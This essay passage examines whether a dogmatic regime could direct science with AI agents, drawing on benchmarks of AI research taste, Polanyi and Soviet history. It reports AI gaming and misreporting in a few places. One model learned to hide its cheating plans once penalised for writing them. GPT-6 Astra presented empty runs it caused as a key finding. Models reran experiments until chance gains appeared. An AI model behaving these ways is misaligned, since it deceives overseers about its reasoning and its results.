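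Veitch (2025), a legal scholar in Hong Kong, doubts that any state can keep control of AI agents that learn and act by themselves. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that such agents are moving beyond the reach of law. Veitch argues that punishment has no effect on them, and that the more a state builds them into its own work, the less able it is to govern them. Veitch thinks authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies, just as even the strictest government can't stop the wind from blowing pollution over its borders.

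Veitch argues from legal theory and does not test how well states control their AI. The Chinese audits suggest that control over what chatbots tell the public works quite well. It is harder to keep an agent within its orders for days while it does work that few people understand, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra gives Veitch some support on that point. Open societies have the same problem, so unreliable AI would set a fanatical regime back relative to its rivals only if the regime were worse at finding the faults, which it probably would be.

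### Which doctrines touch the research

The evidence so far suggests that the harm a dogma does to research depends mostly on how much of the work it bears on. The table gives some examples.

| Doctrine | Research it would leave alone | Research it would damage |
|---|---|---|
| A massacre never happened | Physics, chemistry, engineering | History, predicting unrest |
| Plants and animals pass on traits they acquire during life (Soviet biology under Trofim Lysenko) | Physics, engineering | Plant breeding, medicine |
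| Relativity is "Jewish physics" | Most of chemistry and biology | Nuclear weapons, satellite navigation |
| The outgroup is inferior | Most engineering | Medicine, judging an enemy's strength |
| The leader is always right | Whatever he has no opinion on | Everything else |

China's censorship belongs mostly in the first row, so R1's scores are a poor guide to what would happen to an AI in the last row. Pan and Roberts argue that a narrow dogma does little harm to an AI's research, and the evidence supports them for laboratory science.

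But even narrow dogma weakens a regime's understanding of its own society. Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek had refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. She also described the political scientist Eddie Yang's argument that censorship makes AI worse at censoring. A model learns to recognise dangerous posts from examples, but frightened people write few of them, so the model fails when a crisis comes and people suddenly write many.

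Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, make a similar argument about surveillance, and add that officials distort the data to please their superiors. They also point out that searching for rare things produces mostly false alarms. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and catches most of the ten but wrongly flags thousands of others.

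The same arithmetic applies to a regime that screens its AIs' research for heresy. If ten reports in a million contradicted the doctrine, a checker that was 99% accurate would also stop about 10,000 that didn't. The regime could do without that 1% of its research. Losing the ten would be more serious if they were the most important discoveries, as results that contradict what everybody believes sometimes are.

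A regime could also let its AI reason freely and punish only what it publishes. Scientists could then read heresy in the AI's written reasoning, as CrowdStrike could read R1's plans for the customers it refused. If officials objected and trained the AI to stop, they might only teach it to hide its thoughts. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and it kept cheating without mentioning those plans. The regime would then lose the record it needs to check whether the research is honest.

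Rulers have sometimes given up a dogma that interfered with their goals. By one account, Soviet ideologues were preparing a conference in 1949 to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the atomic project, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, whether the theories really were unacceptable. Kurchatov answered that rejecting them would mean rejecting the bomb as well, and the conference never took place. An AI trained to agree that the theories were false might have designed a worse bomb, or designed a good one and still told Beria that the theories were false. Either way, it would not have warned him that the bomb depended on them.

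## Who chooses what to work on

An AI can reason well and report honestly but still work on the wrong problem. If a country had set all its best engineers to work on airships in 1930, it would have ended the decade with excellent airships and no modern aeroplanes. Researchers call the skill of choosing problems well "research taste". A dogmatic government tends to be bad at this, because it rules out some directions before anyone has tried them and favours others because they suit its doctrine. Such a government could own thousands of AI scientists and still get little useful research from them.

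### Why many judges choose better than one

Michael Polanyi, whose idea of tacit knowledge came up earlier, also made the best-known argument against central direction of science. A 1935 visit to the Soviet Union drew him into the subject. Beddelem recounts that Polanyi met Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik who was executed on Stalin's orders in 1938, and that Bukharin saw no contradiction between comprehensive planning of science and limited academic freedom.

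In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) compares research to a large jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish as fast as possible. If each helper takes an equal share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces fit together. If each gets a full set, the group does little better than its best member. The helpers do best when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, because each piece one of them places shows the others what they can do next. Putting one person in charge would limit the group to what that person can notice.

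Scientists coordinate their work by publishing it. Nobody understands more than a tiny part of science, but each scientist can judge the work in neighbouring fields, and these areas of competence overlap all the way from astronomy to medicine. These overlapping judgements let money and posts move towards the fields that are yielding most, although no one person can see them all. Polanyi's example is the chair of physics at Manchester, which went in turn to specialists in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. Each time, the university picked the most eminent physicist it could attract, whatever their specialty. When the Royal Society tried in 1945 to list the subjects that British universities were neglecting, Polanyi helped to compile the chemistry list and found it vague and trivial. The universities ignored the lists.

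When scientists choose independently, it is more likely that someone will pick an important direction. For example, suppose each scientist has a one in ten chance of picking the research direction that will turn out to be important. If ten scientists choose independently, the chance that at least one picks it is 65%. If a ministry with no better judgment chooses one direction for all ten, the chance is 10%. The ministry gets ten times as much work done on whatever it picks, but that helps only if it already knows what it wants.

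Polanyi deliberately left industrial and government laboratories out of his argument against central direction, and that is a large exception. The Manhattan Project was centrally directed research on a huge scale, and it worked because physicists already had good reason to think a bomb was possible. Polanyi also overstated the rest of his argument. He claimed that central direction would bring science virtually to a standstill, and he credited every Soviet success to scientists who had chosen their own problems, a claim that is hard to imagine any evidence counting against. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes the warnings seriously but thinks the conclusions should be more moderate. A more moderate version is that central direction can work well when the goal is known but is bad at finding new goals.

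### Two Soviet decisions

Polanyi's example of a decree is the Soviet suppression of genetics, which he says lasted 25 years. In August 1948, with Stalin's backing, Trofim Lysenko had the Soviet academy of agriculture condemn genetics as bourgeois and false. Geneticists lost their posts, and the ban was still in force in 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge.

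The Soviet decision to copy IBM's computers is a less clear-cut case. In the 1960s Soviet institutes were building many computers that could not run each other's programs. Soviet officials wanted something like IBM's System/360, a family of machines of different sizes, announced in 1964, that all ran the same software. In December 1969, after two years of argument, the ministry in charge decided to copy IBM's design. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, the fastest Soviet computer of its day, opposed the plan. Bashir Rameev, another leading designer, wanted to work with the British company ICL instead, and gave up his post on the project.

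The first machines of the new Soviet series appeared in 1972, two years after IBM announced the successor to the 360. From then on, Soviet factories mostly copied designs that IBM was already replacing.

People often put too much of the blame for the decline of Soviet computing on this decision. Soviet industry was already behind in electronic components, and the country was short of programmers, so it made sense to want free use of IBM's enormous stock of software. The officials overruled several of their best designers because they preferred a known design to an uncertain one, as central authorities normally do, and not out of dogma. In doing so, they gave up much of the Soviet Union's capacity to find a better direction of its own.

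### How well AI chooses experiments

If AI had good research taste, a regime might not need Lebedev or Rameev. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and measures the last two. Its eight tasks are problems in AI development, such as choosing good training data or predicting which answers people will prefer. The model under test only describes experiments in words, and a second AI, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code and reports back. This separates taste from programming skill. The model under test has 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, so a poorly chosen experiment wastes a large part of the budget.

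Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant subjects, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two people attempted each task with the same coding AI, and the best human attempt was the benchmark.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that benchmark, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. It would typically need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40. Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. GPT-4, released in 2023, had 3% of the experts' efficiency. AI models' efficiency relative to the experts doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then.

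These efficiency gains would greatly help a regime short of chips, since an AI that needs half as many experiments to reach a good result can do as much as one with twice the hardware. But the models' final scores have improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

TasteVal also gives its researchers a clean score after every experiment, which a ruler usually can't do. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in four of the tasks, so the model had to work out its own measure of progress. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop could be chance, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the human experts always had the score. Still, this version of the test looks most like ordinary research.

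Jaffe and Sherburn then checked how original the work was by having an AI sort 540 of the models' final submissions according to whether they tuned a known method, combined several, modified one, or invented something new. None of the 540 contained an invention, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention, so although good tuning and combining was enough to win, we can't infer much about whether machines are less original than people.

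The strongest people were better than the models at telling real improvements from random variation. These people first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The experts designed their experiments without AI help, so TasteVal compares people alone with machines alone. It does not measure how much better an expert working with Opus 5.5 would do than Opus 5.5 alone. A regime whose rivals have both experts and AI would want that figure most.

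### How well AI chooses problems

Picking problems is harder to test because good researchers disagree about which ones are good. In Anthropic's TASTE test, a model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The first set of human judgements matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Anthropic kept the 92 pairs that people felt strongly about, and estimates that researchers agree with the final answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models tested, at 60%.

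So the model is worse than a typical expert at predicting what experts will prefer. But the experts' disagreement supports Polanyi. If able people in one small field differ this much about what is worth doing, an authority that lets one of them decide for everybody discards most of the good guesses.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. The October version covered 11 tasks, and the best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing.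 It then presented the blanks as a key finding about those models' abilities.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which included newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. If a minister let an AI choose between its own proposals and those of the country's remaining scientists, it would therefore tend to choose its own, even when the scientists had the better idea.

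Epoch's staff set the standard and did the grading, so a failure there may partly reflect the habits of one small research group. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test with a more objective standard. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training technique, and compared the results with those of a technique published too recently for either model to have seen. The better attempt achieved at most 15% of the published technique's gains once they allowed for its slower training, and it seems to have been a copy of older methods. Both models also repeated near-identical runs until one looked like progress by chance.

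Owen and Bye also ran the test with newer models whose training data probably included the paper, and gave Fable 5 the paper itself. None matched the original result, so part of the difficulty was in carrying out a good idea rather than having one. The test covers only one invention so far, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement.

### One mathematician and a team of agents

If AI can design experiments but is still weak at choosing problems, a regime could keep a few people to choose them. A recent example from mathematics suggests how few it might need. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of AI agents did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4, and one mathematician, Carlo Pagano, guided them. A computer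 checked the main theorems.

Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If we include the square root of −5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly a number system fails in this way, and in the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra conjectured how often each kind of class group should appear.

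One person was enough here, but Pagano was an unusual one, since he and Peter Koymans had proved Stevenhagen's conjecture, a closely related problem, in 2022. Number theorists had also largely chosen his problem for him, having agreed for 40 years that it was important. A regime can read the same lists of famous open problems as everyone else, so it could make a lot of progress in mathematics by relying on other people's judgment of which problems matter.

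If each area of a subject needs its own judge like Pagano, the number of judges needed grows with the number of areas. The standard classification of mathematics has 63 main areas and about 6,000 finer ones. Depending on how much of the subject one person can judge, a regime might need anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand judges to direct its agents across mathematics. Better AI would let each judge cover more. But if only humans can still choose what to work on, a rival with more judges will get more done.

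The people who choose research problems would need the freedom to call a project hopeless, even one their superiors had announced, because choosing a good problem means rejecting many others. They would not need to be free thinkers about politics. Rulers rarely have opinions about pure mathematics, and Soviet mathematicians did superb work under a government that censored almost everything else. The regime would also have to tolerate who these people were, whereas the Nazis forced Jewish mathematicians out of Göttingen.

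Pagano learned to judge problems by working on them. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that a scientific community must keep using its skills and passing them on, or it will lose the ability to question its machines. In the long run, a regime that kept 50 old scientists to judge problems and let agents do all the research would have nowhere to train the next 50.

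Heidari and Mohseni go further, arguing that people should choose the questions even if AI would choose better ones. They imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly. Somebody still has to decide what to ask, and they think that decision gets its authority from open deliberation among the people it affects. A fanatical regime would fail that test and might not care, since the oracle would still give it a working vaccine. Their argument is about what science is for, so it doesn't address whether the regime would fall behind. But however good AI became, the ruler would still choose what to ask, and if he never asked whether his farm policy was causing a famine, the oracle wouldn't tell him.

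### Whether copies of one model think alike

A regime might try to recreate Polanyi's republic of science with AI agents. A thousand agents reading one shared log can each see what all the others have done, like the people working on Polanyi's puzzle. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes something like this, a market in which AI agents and people bid for laboratory time and other scarce resources. Such a system would suit a ruler who wants the benefits of independent judgement without having to rely on independent people.

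If the ten scientists were replaced by ten copies of one model that always made the same choice, the chance of finding the important direction would be 10%, the same as under the ministry. Real copies vary because each answer is partly random, but they vary less than people do. Lennart Meincke and colleagues asked people in 2025 to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Working independently, nine of those who used ChatGPT gave their toy the same name, Build-a-Breeze Castle.

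Running models from several companies would help only partly. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when models from two laboratories failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. Toloka sells evaluation services and tested office work under company rules, so this is only weak evidence about research. But the companies train on much of the same text, so their models probably share some blind spots.

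Human scientists who use AI also seem to concentrate on the same topics. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6% and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so it draws people towards established questions. Most of the AI-assisted papers relied on older and narrower kinds of AI than present-day agents, and more ambitious scientists may have adopted AI sooner, which would explain some of the gains in papers and citations. The narrowing is small so far, but it happened among scientists who were free to choose their topics. A regime that relied on one state-approved model would have less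 to counteract it.

Instead of choosing among research directions, a regime could order each copy of its AI to take a different one until it had tried them all. That may be a good plan in mathematics and programming, but it is too expensive in fields that depend on physical experiments. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but that somebody has to make a crystal to check the prediction, and that one estimate puts the cost of bringing a new drug to market at $2.6 billion. As ideas become easier to produce, more of the work consists of deciding which to test. The regime would also be limited to the directions that the model can generate, and none of the experiments that Jaffe and Sherburn examined went beyond recombining and modifying what was already in the literature.

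### Taking direction from others

The strongest counterargument is that a regime can let other countries choose what to work on and then copy what succeeds. If one idea in ten works, the country in the lead has to test ten to find it, while a country that waits for the results has to test only one. Chinese AI companies have kept up with American ones partly by doing this.

The follower still has to make the borrowed idea work, which the models in Owen and Bye's test could not fully do even when given the paper. The follower also depends on the leader being open. A laboratory that publishes its methods shows followers which direction it chose and saves them most of the work. One that only sells a product reveals that something is possible, and one that keeps its best system for internal use reveals almost nothing. AI companies have been moving toward keeping their most capable models for internal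 use.

Research directions copied from others also suit the circumstances of whoever chose them. Some methods, for example, pay off only on enormous clusters of chips, which the regime may not have. The mismatch is worst in weapons research. If a rival builds a new kind of missile in secret, the regime needs a defence against that particular missile and has nobody to copy it from.

*The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, an essay on planning research when machines do most of it, adds a reason to doubt that watching rivals is enough. It argues that researchers learn whether a new capability is within reach by trying to build it. A follower sees which attempts succeeded but misses what the leader learned from those that nearly did. The essay also argues that as automation makes everything easier to build, the choice of what to build first matters more. If that is right, AI makes a regime's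 lack of people who can judge what to work on a greater disadvantage, because its rivals can act on a good choice within weeks.

The argument that a regime can follow research done elsewhere assumes that it is willing to. The Soviet leadership was pragmatic enough in 1969 to admit that an American company, IBM, had the better idea and to copy it. It was not that pragmatic in 1948, when British and American geneticists were publishing their results in open journals and Soviet biologists could easily have followed them. Lysenko dominated Soviet genetics until after Khrushchev fell in October 1964, by which time biologists abroad had worked out much of the genetic code.
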